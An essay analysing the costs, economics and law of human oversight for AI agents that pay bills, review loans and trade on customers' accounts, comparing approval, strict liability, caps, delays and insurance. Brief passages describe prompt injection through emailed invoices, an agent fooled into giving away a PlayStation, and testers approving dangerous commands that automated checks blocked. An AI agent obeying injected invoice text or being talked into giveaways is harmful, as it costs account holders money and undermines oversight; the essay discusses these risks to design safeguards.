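A delay should work best against a fraudster who rushes the victim, such as a fake bank employee on the phone. It would do little against a romance scammer who has spent months winning a victim's trust and can easily wait another day. With the false electricity invoice, a few hours would give Ruth time to ring the company on the number printed on an old bill.

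## What oversight costs

Oversight takes time and money, and the burden falls on different people. If Ruth's bank holds the electricity payment for a few hours while she rings the company, she has to make a phone call. If it holds the payment for a week, she may owe a late fee. If bank staff make the call for her, somebody has to pay them.

### Five costs and who pays them

| Cost | Example | Who pays |
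|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | An employee or Ruth looks at each payment | The bank, or Ruth with her own unpaid time |
| Delay | Spare cash reaches her savings a day late | Ruth |
| Good actions wrongly stopped | The bank holds a genuine repair bill | Ruth, the builder and the bank's call centre |
| Compliance work | Lawyers, records, training, software changes | The firm, then partly its customers through prices |
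| Services not offered | A bank decides that an agent isn't worth launching | Households that would have used it, and the bank |

Reviewers' time is the easiest cost to estimate. A bank with 100,000 households that each make ten payments a month needs about 20 employees to spend ten seconds reviewing each payment. At $60,000 a year per employee, the bank pays $1.2 million a year, which is $12 per household or ten cents per payment. If a customer, Ruth, reviews her own payments instead and spends 33 seconds on each, it takes her 66 minutes a year, worth $22 at $20 an hour. That is $10 more than the bank saves, but she looks at each payment for three times as long and knows more about her bills.

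The delay caused by human review usually costs very little. If $1,800 reaches a 4 percent savings account a day late, the account holder loses about 20 cents. But if the deposit on a house arrives a day late, they could lose the house.

The largest cost of oversight may come from services that firms decide not to offer, and it doesn't appear in any firm's accounts. If approval rules discourage Ruth's bank from launching a savings agent, she could lose at least $256 a year in interest on her idle $8,000, over twenty times the cost of having staff review her payments. She could move the money herself, but many people don't.

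Firms complain mostly about staff time. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked the Financial Stability Board in July not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argued that for lower-risk and internal uses, automated controls and alerts may be effective and easier to sustain than manual steps "that are not value-adding". Its members would save on wages if regulators agreed, but the argument is reasonable for software that drafts internal memos, though weaker as a case against checking payments from customers' accounts.

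### Government forecasts

A study for the European Commission (2022) put the cost of human oversight at €7,764 a year for a typical AI system worth €170,000. It was done before lawmakers had settled the AI Act's text. The researchers assumed that a firm would need a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time (€6,400), some extra software (€500) and 27 hours of other staff time at €32 an hour (€864). They warned that nobody yet knew what kind of oversight would count as meaningful. Most of the experts at one of their workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

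That sum pays for the ability to oversee a system. Having people review individual decisions would cost far more. Suppose Aoife's bank receives 200,000 loan applications a year and an officer spends five minutes on each. At the study's hourly rate, the bank would spend about €533,000, nearly 70 times the estimate. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to open each application, so the study's estimate of the cost of compliance may still be right.

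The study assumed that developers, the firms that use their systems and end users would eventually share the cost equally. It left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, and did not fully count the cost of delays in bringing products to market. Some firms said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. Small firms have the most reason to, because much of the cost doesn't shrink with the size of the business. The study estimated that a firm with 50 employees and no quality management system would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set one up, maintain it and have one product certified. That excludes the cost of meeting the requirements themselves, including human oversight. The Act as passed does not require outside certification for credit scoring. Nobody can compare these estimates with actual spending until the duties start in December 2027.

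The UK government estimated how much firms would save from a looser rule. Its impact assessment for the Data (Use and Access) Act expects the measures on AI and machine learning, including the one on automated decisions, to save businesses £7.0 million a year, with a range from £0.7 million to £19.4 million. This too is a forecast, and it rests on a short chain of assumptions:

- About 835,000 businesses use AI with personal data, and 13 percent of them find the regulator's guidance unclear.
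- Each of those spends £1,278 a year on legal advice, or £139 million in total.
- A fifth of that advice concerns matters that the Act clarifies, and clearer law saves a quarter of that fifth.

The result is £6.9 million, and fewer customer complaints add less than £0.1 million. The government acknowledges that it had little evidence for the last step.

The saving is therefore almost entirely lawyers' fees. The calculation leaves out the wages saved when employees no longer have to decide before the software acts, which could be a much larger amount. It also leaves out the losses of customers who receive a wrong decision and never ask for a person to review it.

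The estimate may also assume too many firms. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment from the UK's data protection regulator, puts the number of businesses that use automated decision-making at about 44,000. With that number and the government's other assumptions, the saving falls below £0.4 million a year. The larger figure makes sense only if the new law encourages many other firms to automate, or clears up doubts for firms that only use AI to assist their staff. The ICO also expects reading its new guidance to cost each organisation £111, or £4.9 million in total.

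California's forecasts are much larger. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimated that its proposed rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year. The rules were part of a $3.5 billion package that also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The agency multiplied the estimated hours for each task by wages and the number of businesses affected, and assumed that later years would cost a fraction of the first. Its first-year estimates for the automated decision rules ranged from $358 million to $1.4 billion. It could not put a dollar value on what consumers would gain from those rules.

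The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) called the forecast too low. It calculated that pay rates 30 percent higher would add more than $1 billion to the cost of the package, and said the main burden would be the lasting effect on operating costs and productivity, which the forecast left out. CalChamber lobbies for the businesses that would pay, but it is right about the omission. The European and British estimates leave out similar effects.

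The California Privacy Protection Agency then narrowed the rules to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, as it explained in its replies to public comments. It also eased other parts of the package. National Law Review (2025) reported a projected saving of about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64 percent. The forecast ten-year cost of the whole package fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a typical business will spend between $6,058 and $65,312 at first and $20,431 a year after that, and lists the cost that businesses will pass on to individuals as "unknown". These totals don't show how much of the fall came from changes to the rules on automated decisions.

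Some of the saving may come from a change in which costs the forecast includes. A lender whose employee properly reviews each decision now falls outside the automated decision rules, so it has no cost of complying with them. The forecast leaves out the employee's wages, which are still a cost of oversight.

### Prices and abandoned payments

Investment advice is one of the few services that companies sell both with and without human advisers, so actual prices are available for comparison. In 2025 Betterment charged 0.25 percent of assets a year for its automated service and 0.65 percent for a plan with access to human advisers. Vanguard charged about 0.30 percent for a service combining automation with human advisers. Advisers who manage a portfolio personally commonly charge around 1 percent.

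| Service | Yearly fee on $100,000 |
|---|---|
| Automated | $250 |
| Mixed | $300 to $650 |
| Human adviser | About $1,000 |

The gap between the rows overstates the cost of oversight, because the higher fees also pay for conversations, retirement planning and finding new clients. The check that Canadian regulators expect is far cheaper. If a representative costs the firm $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on a new client's answers, the firm pays $10 once per client. A yearly sample of 300 files, at 20 minutes each, costs $6,000, or six cents an account at a firm with 100,000 accounts. A robo-adviser could add either check without customers noticing the price difference. The French savings plans showed that letting clients keep the final say is also cheap.

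The best-known figure for payments is a forecast made before strong customer authentication took effect in 2019. The research firm 451 Research estimated that European online businesses could lose €57 billion in the first year as shoppers gave up at the extra step. The payments company Stripe, which sells software that reduces such losses, commissioned the work.

Even an exact count of abandoned payments would overstate the cost. Suppose 50 of 1,000 shoppers fail to complete a €60 purchase of shoes, an apparent loss of €3,000 in sales. If ten of them were thieves with stolen cards and 25 bought the same shoes elsewhere, only 15 sales, worth €900, were lost altogether. The 25 sales that moved to competitors matter to the shop but not to the economy. Ruth's case is different because she is paying an electricity bill. If she ignores her agent's request, the bill goes unpaid and she owes a late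 fee.

### When a review pays for itself

A review pays for itself when, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs:

error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of a review + cost of wrongly stopped actions

The last term is the share of good actions that the reviewer stops multiplied by what each stop costs.

Suppose a review costs $0.50, which buys about 50 seconds of a bank employee's time. Suppose also that 0.2 percent of an agent's payments are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those. Reviewing 1,000 payments would then cost $500 and catch one of the two wrong payments. If we ignore wrongly stopped payments, the review saves money only when the error it catches would have cost more than $500.

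The table varies the detection rate, then adds a cost of $5, in delay and phone calls, for each good payment the reviewer stops. The amounts are rounded.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | No good payments stopped | 1% stopped | 5% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $280 | $310 | $420 |
| 50% | $500 | $550 | $750 |
| 25% | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,500 |
| 10% | $2,500 | $2,750 | $3,750 |

If detection falls from 50 to 10 percent, the threshold rises from $500 to $2,500. Ruth's $1,400 invoice is worth reviewing at 50 percent detection but not at 10 percent. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, a rate that would put the threshold at about $1,840. After 50 or more requests, their refusal rate fell to 5 percent, which would raise the threshold to $5,000.

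The error rate matters just as much, and fraud affects far fewer than 0.2 percent of ordinary payments. If one transfer in 50,000 is fraudulent and a reviewer catches half of the fraud, reviewing every transfer would pay for itself only if a fraud cost at least $50,000.

Approval triggers lower the cost of each caught error by sending the reviewer payments that are more likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments with two errors, suppose that 50 payments go to new bank details and contain 80 percent of the errors. Reviewing only those 50 costs $25 and catches 0.8 errors on average, or about $31 per caught error. Reviewing the other 950 would cost $475 and catch another 0.2 errors, or $2,375 per caught error. Reviewing every payment therefore costs twenty times as much as reviewing the 50 and catches only a quarter more errors.

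Software can also do some of the reviewing. A check that costs one cent and catches half the errors is worth paying for if an error costs more than $10. It also leaves fewer errors for a human reviewer to find. Suppose software first removes 89 percent of the errors, as Anthropic's automated check did with dangerous commands. A person then reviews everything at $0.50 per review and catches half of the remaining errors. That human review is worth paying for only if an error costs at least about $4,500.

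The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If a bank's terms make Ruth liable for her agent's payments, the bank can count its own loss as zero, and then no review is ever worth the cost to the bank. Ruth, though, would happily pay 50 cents to have someone check the $1,400 invoice.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule should count as a loss only what the victim cannot get back. If Ruth lives in Dublin and her electricity company mistakenly collects €1,400 by direct debit, she has eight weeks to claim it back, so reviewing the payment afterwards works nearly as well as reviewing it beforehand. If her agent sends the same sum to a fraudster, the money is probably gone. A firm that uses the average loss across both cases will review too many recoverable payments and too few unrecoverable ones.

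Rare disasters are also easy to miss in an average. Suppose one error in 1,000 causes a customer to lose her house, a loss the firm values at $100,000, and the rest cost $50 each. The average loss is about $150, well below the $500 threshold, so under the rule the firm would review nothing. It would do better to apply the rule separately to payments that could end in disaster, such as house deposits. Even then, the $100,000 is a guess, and money may not make up for losing a house.

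The rule also applies the same $500 threshold to every customer, whatever their balance. A $400 mistake is an annoyance to someone with $50,000 in savings, but it may mean eviction proceedings for someone with $450 and rent due. Neither customer would get a review. A bank could instead set the threshold as a share of the balance, for example by reviewing any unusual payment that takes more than a fifth of the money in the account. Poorer customers would then get more requests and spend more time answering them.

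Finally, the rule assumes that errors happen independently. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent overpay 100,000 electricity bills by $50 each, a total of $5 million. Each error is far below the threshold, so a bank that follows the rule reviews none of them. If the bank instead held the batch and had someone read 50 of the payments, at a cost of $25, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one. She could then stop the other 99,950 payments without reading them.

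## Should the law require a human?

A bank has good reason to have someone read 50 payments before it releases 100,000. That alone doesn't show that a law should make it do so. The usual case for such a law is about preventing errors:

1. Agents that act on other people's accounts make harmful errors.
2. A human can detect those errors in time.
3. The human will then intervene.
4. No cheaper safeguard does as well.
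5. Therefore the law should require a human to approve or supervise what agents do.

### The argument from errors

Agents clearly make errors, but people make them too, and agents are improving. Ruth sometimes forgets a bill, and a human trader typed 58 million into the wrong box at Citigroup. Gardhouse and colleagues report that when Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with newer models and a second agent as "CEO", results in the company's own offices improved substantially. The same system then gave away a PlayStation at the Wall Street Journal. An agent that is reliable in one place may fail in another, especially where people try to exploit it. Its errors can also spread further than Ruth's, since one faulty update may affect 100,000 households on the same morning. The premise holds, though nobody seems to have measured whether account holders lose more money with agents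 than without them.

Whether a human can detect an error in time depends on where the error occurs. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) of the AI Act wrongly assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour and halt it in real time. Household payments are an easier case, because most can wait until the evening and Ruth needs no technical skill to know that she quit the gym. She can catch a wrong payee or an unexpected bill, but she will probably miss a flawed forecast or bank details that the agent changed a week earlier.

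The weakest premise behind a legal requirement is that the human will intervene. In Anthropic's test, 86 percent of testers approved an obviously dangerous command. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a simulated fire in 2016 in which every participant followed a robot guide that had already malfunctioned instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Supporters of a requirement can rightly reply that people do better with fewer requests and clearer screens, but the law would then have to regulate the screens, the number of requests and the reviewers' workload too. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) similarly conclude in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of just adding a person to it.

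Cheaper safeguards often do better than human review. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the commands that most testers approved. But software has no way to detect that Ruth already paid the electricity bill by phone, and if the checker runs on the same underlying model as the agent, both may make the same mistake. Bauer includes such shared errors in an economic model of oversight. So the premise that human review works better fails for most routine payments but holds for the few that depend on something only Ruth knows.

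Even if all four premises were true, firms might provide the human without a law. They might not, because their terms often leave the loss with Ruth. But a legislature could instead make firms bear the loss and let them decide whether a human is the best way to avoid it.

Nannini and colleagues describe a narrower test used by Spain's data protection authority. Under its "rule of 2", an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data, and takes autonomous action that affects people. This combination makes prompt injection dangerous. Ruth's agent does all three whenever it opens an emailed invoice, checks her balance and pays. If her provider removed one of them, for example by letting the agent pay only bills that arrive through a verified billing service, the test would no longer require a human.

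### Reasons that don't depend on catching errors

Some reasons to require a human reviewer would still apply even if reviewers never caught an error. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act and fairness, separates the claim that overseers reduce errors from the claims that they provide accountability and empathy. Crootof and colleagues likewise distinguish correcting errors from giving reasons for a decision, protecting people's dignity and taking responsibility.

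A person should be responsible for what an AI agent does, because nobody can fine or dismiss software. This is a good reason to have an accountable person, but it doesn't justify requiring someone to approve each payment. A British senior manager, for example, is accountable for systems whose individual actions she never sees. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a firm also remains responsible for personal data when an employee approves what its agent proposes, though no court has yet divided responsibility between the firm and the employee. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats an overseer as effective only if she is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. An employee who can neither understand nor change a decision is a poor choice to answer for it.

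**A person is owed a human hearing.** When a bank closes Ruth's account, she may want to explain herself to someone who understands what it means to miss the rent. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that courts and government agencies owe people a human hearing. It cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court held that whoever decides a case must also hear it. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Melanie Fink's view that people are not great at checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give those affected an "ear".

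The obvious objection is cost, since half an hour of an employee's time could cost more than a disputed $20. A firm could refund small claims automatically and save its staff for closed accounts and refused loans. The argument also applies only to organisations with power over someone. It supports having the bank review its decisions on request, but has little to do with whether Ruth's own agent should ask her before it pays a bill.

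Consent must come from the account holder. Suppose an agent correctly calculates that Ruth would be better off selling the shares her father left her. She may still refuse, because the shares are hers and she wants to keep them. She would have that right however accurate the agent was, and a bank employee could not consent for her.

People have long delegated such choices, to stockbrokers for example, so consent need not mean approving every action. But Ruth has to know roughly what she is delegating. "Pay my bills" covers paying her electricity bill but not selling her shares. On this argument, the agent must ask for her consent when it starts and whenever it would go beyond what she agreed to. If Ruth developed dementia, the agent should ask whoever holds legal authority over her affairs.

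These arguments therefore call for different humans. A law that only says "a human must be involved" could be satisfied by the wrong one.

### Who gets the blame

Adding a human can also leave that person worse off. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology.

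One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. News reports focused on the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that plane.

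In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Htin notes that Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. The driver was careless, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely needs help, which people do badly.

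Critics fear that Article 14 of the AI Act will have the same effect. Nannini and colleagues report that Fink calls the overseer under that article a "liability sponge", someone who takes blame that belongs elsewhere. Htin argues that a regulator who mandates a task humans cannot reliably perform is in effect mandating a breach of duty. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the software's provider must enable Aoife to stay aware of automation bias, although the bias arises at the bank, where she does the work.

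This criticism seems too strong when applied to bank staff. The AI Act's fines fall on companies, and a customer who loses money would normally sue the bank because it can pay. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, but its examples come from cars, defence and healthcare. Aoife is more likely to lose her job than to be sued.

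The criticism fits Ruth's case much better. If her phone shows "Bill ready. Approve?" and she taps it, the bank and the agent provider can both say that she authorised the $1,400, so the approval step gives her much less protection than it gives them.

Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed. In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while displaying an error that suggested it had delivered no dose, so the technicians had no way to know. Months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported the accidents. The law could hold an agent provider to a similar standard if it required the provider to keep a record of each approval screen. The law could then make Ruth bear the loss only if the provider proves that her screen showed the payee, the amount and anything unusual its software had detected.

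### Proof before reliance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green criticised oversight rules for resting on an untested assumption. Green would instead have regulators presume that human oversight doesn't work until the institution shows that it does. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence for its proposed form of oversight. The public would then review that case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval. Green calls this institutional oversight.

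His proposal concerns governments, but a financial regulator could adapt it by taking the public's place as reviewer. Suppose a bank wants to rely on staff to catch fraudulent payments. It plants 100 bad payments among real ones, and the staff catch 60. The true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent, which is precise enough to work out which payments are worth reviewing. Without planted payments, the bank would need about 5 million transfers to get 100 real frauds, and it might never learn about some of those frauds.

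*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that regulators can use checklists to confirm that a firm has its documents in order, but cannot easily use them to tell whether oversight is effective. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the same distinction when it defines an overseer as someone who must be prepared and able to intervene. Someone who approves everything without judgement doesn't qualify, even if no payment can go out without her approval.

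Test results can go out of date. Bauer argues that the ability to oversee a system decays precisely when the system is good, so staff who pass in March may fail in December. Bauer would have providers back their claims by promising to pay if the oversight fails. The planted payments may also fail to keep up with fraudsters' new methods. Neither problem is a good reason to skip the test, but the bank would have to repeat it with new kinds of fraud. Requiring proof of oversight would be excessive for a firm that relies mainly on spending caps, so the requirement should apply only where the human is the main safeguard.

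### Other ways to protect the account holder

The alternatives to human review are easiest to compare if we ask what each would do about the fraudulent $1,400 invoice.

Strict liability would make the agent provider repay Ruth whether or not it had been careless. Lawyers call the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", and here that is usually the provider. In *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, Zenner calls for a new EU regime under which AI companies share the liability risk, because developers are usually best placed to manage it. *Humans Outside the Loop* similarly proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. Htin prefers negligence, because strict liability could make open-source developers liable for every misuse of their work. Under Htin's approach, a developer would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm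 unless it could show it had followed a recognised standard.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into law by 9 December 2026, makes software makers strictly liable for defects. Nannini and colleagues apply it to an investment agent whose stale data costs a client money. Wachter's *Loopholes in EU AI Regulation* criticizes Europe's liability rules for ignoring financial losses. Wachter's reading is safer because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but excludes purely financial loss. If Ruth lived in Dublin, the directive would not cover her loss on the invoice.

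Britain comes closer to strict liability for fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. It is unclear whether the rule covers a payment that a fraudster tricked an agent into sending.

Other measures limit the loss or undo it. The Mills Review favours limited, revocable authority for agents, which would include spending caps. British law lets banks delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 hours. Nannini and colleagues discuss undo functions, and payers in Europe can already reverse direct debits, which the payee collects. But easy reversal moves the risk to honest sellers like Tom, whose customers could train for a month and then take their money back.

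Senator Warner's draft and Stanford HAI's policy brief both support a duty of loyalty. That duty addresses conflicts of interest but would not help with the invoice, because even a loyal agent can be fooled.

Htin sees insurance as a form of regulation because a firm that adds a safety measure can get a lower premium. The expected loss for one household looks small. If one transfer in 50,000 is a $1,400 fraud and Ruth's agent makes 120 transfers a year, her expected loss is $3.36 a year, or about $34 if agents are ten times easier to fool. Insurers worry more about one flaw that costs 100,000 households $1,400 each, or $140 million. Bauer dates insurers' exclusions for generative AI to January 2026, and Nannini and colleagues report that specialist insurers now cover only narrow risks.

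Automated monitoring with humans handling the exceptions has the support of GFMA, the financial firms' trade association, at least for lower-risk uses.

| Safeguard | Does it stop the $1,400 invoice? | Who bears the loss if it fails? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's approval | If she reads the request | Usually Ruth | Inattention |
| Strict liability | Indirectly, by giving the provider a reason to | The provider | A small provider may go bankrupt |
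| $200 cap | Yes | Ruth, for payments below the cap | Seven invoices for $200 |
| Short delay | If somebody checks in time | Ruth | Patient fraudsters, urgent bills |
| Reversible payment | No, but she can recover the money | The payee or its bank | Dishonest customers |
| Loyalty duty | No | Ruth | Doesn't cover honest mistakes |
| Insurance | No | The insurer, up to a limit | One fault that hits everybody |
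| Monitoring, with humans for exceptions | Probably, if it checks for new bank details | Whoever the law or contract names | Facts that only Ruth knows |

Ruth's approval is the only safeguard here that expresses her consent, but strict liability is a better way to allocate losses. It gives the provider a reason to choose good caps, delays and monitoring without a regulator specifying them. If they fail, the company has to repay Ruth, though this only helps her if it can pay. The law should probably use liability for ordinary payments and require approval only for a short list of actions that are large, hard to reverse or outside what she agreed to.

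### A $20 subscription

Ruth asks her agent to find a way to watch a cycling race, and it signs her up for a streaming service at $20 a month. She wanted to watch the race, the charge is small, and a mandatory approval request would mostly train her to tap "Approve" automatically. Preventing errors is too weak a reason here for the law to require her approval.

Consent is less clear, because she asked for one race and got a subscription that renews until cancelled, at a cost of $240 over a year. The law could address this by requiring the agent to tell her about the subscription at once, remind her before it renews, and cancel as easily as it signed up. If the provider earned a commission from the streaming service, the duty of loyalty would matter too.

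### A transfer of life savings

An email that appears to come from Ruth's bank says her savings are at risk, and her agent prepares to move all $60,000 to a "safe" account. The case for requiring human approval is very strong here. The loss could be permanent, the transfer would be far outside an ordinary instruction to pay bills, and being asked for approval once in several years will not tire her.

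But her approval is not enough, because the fraudster may have convinced her too, as happens in most credit transfer fraud in Europe. She also needs a delay and a second person, such as a bank employee who phones her and asks who told her to move the money. A FINRA rule already lets American brokers hold a withdrawal for 15 business days, and longer after a review, if they reasonably suspect that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over.

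If the $60,000 is a genuine deposit, Ruth could lose the house because of a delay. She could avoid the delay by registering the recipient's account a week before the purchase. Strict liability would still matter, because a provider that had to repay $60,000 would have a strong reason to make the agent check such emails carefully. Muse's cover of $1,000 per claim would barely help.

### 10,000 small trades a day

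Suppose a customer gives an agent $50,000 to trade with, and it makes 10,000 trades a day. At ten seconds each, approving one day's trades would take a person almost 28 hours, so a law requiring prior approval of every trade would in practice either ban the service or lead to oversight in name only.

Consent and control have to come before the agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight should anticipate what an agent does as well as react to it. The customer could approve the strategy and the most she is willing to lose in a day, and a qualified person at the firm could test the agent and set its limits. Suppose a fault then makes the agent lose an average of $5 on every trade. If nothing stopped it, it would lose the whole $50,000 in one day. With an automatic halt at a loss of $1,000, it would stop after 200 trades, or about eight minutes into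 a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. A person would then decide whether to restart it.

The halt protects only one account. If 5,000 customers use the same agent and it sells the same shares for all of them, each customer may stay within her limit while the price collapses. Someone at the broker or the exchange has to watch the combined orders and have the power to stop them.
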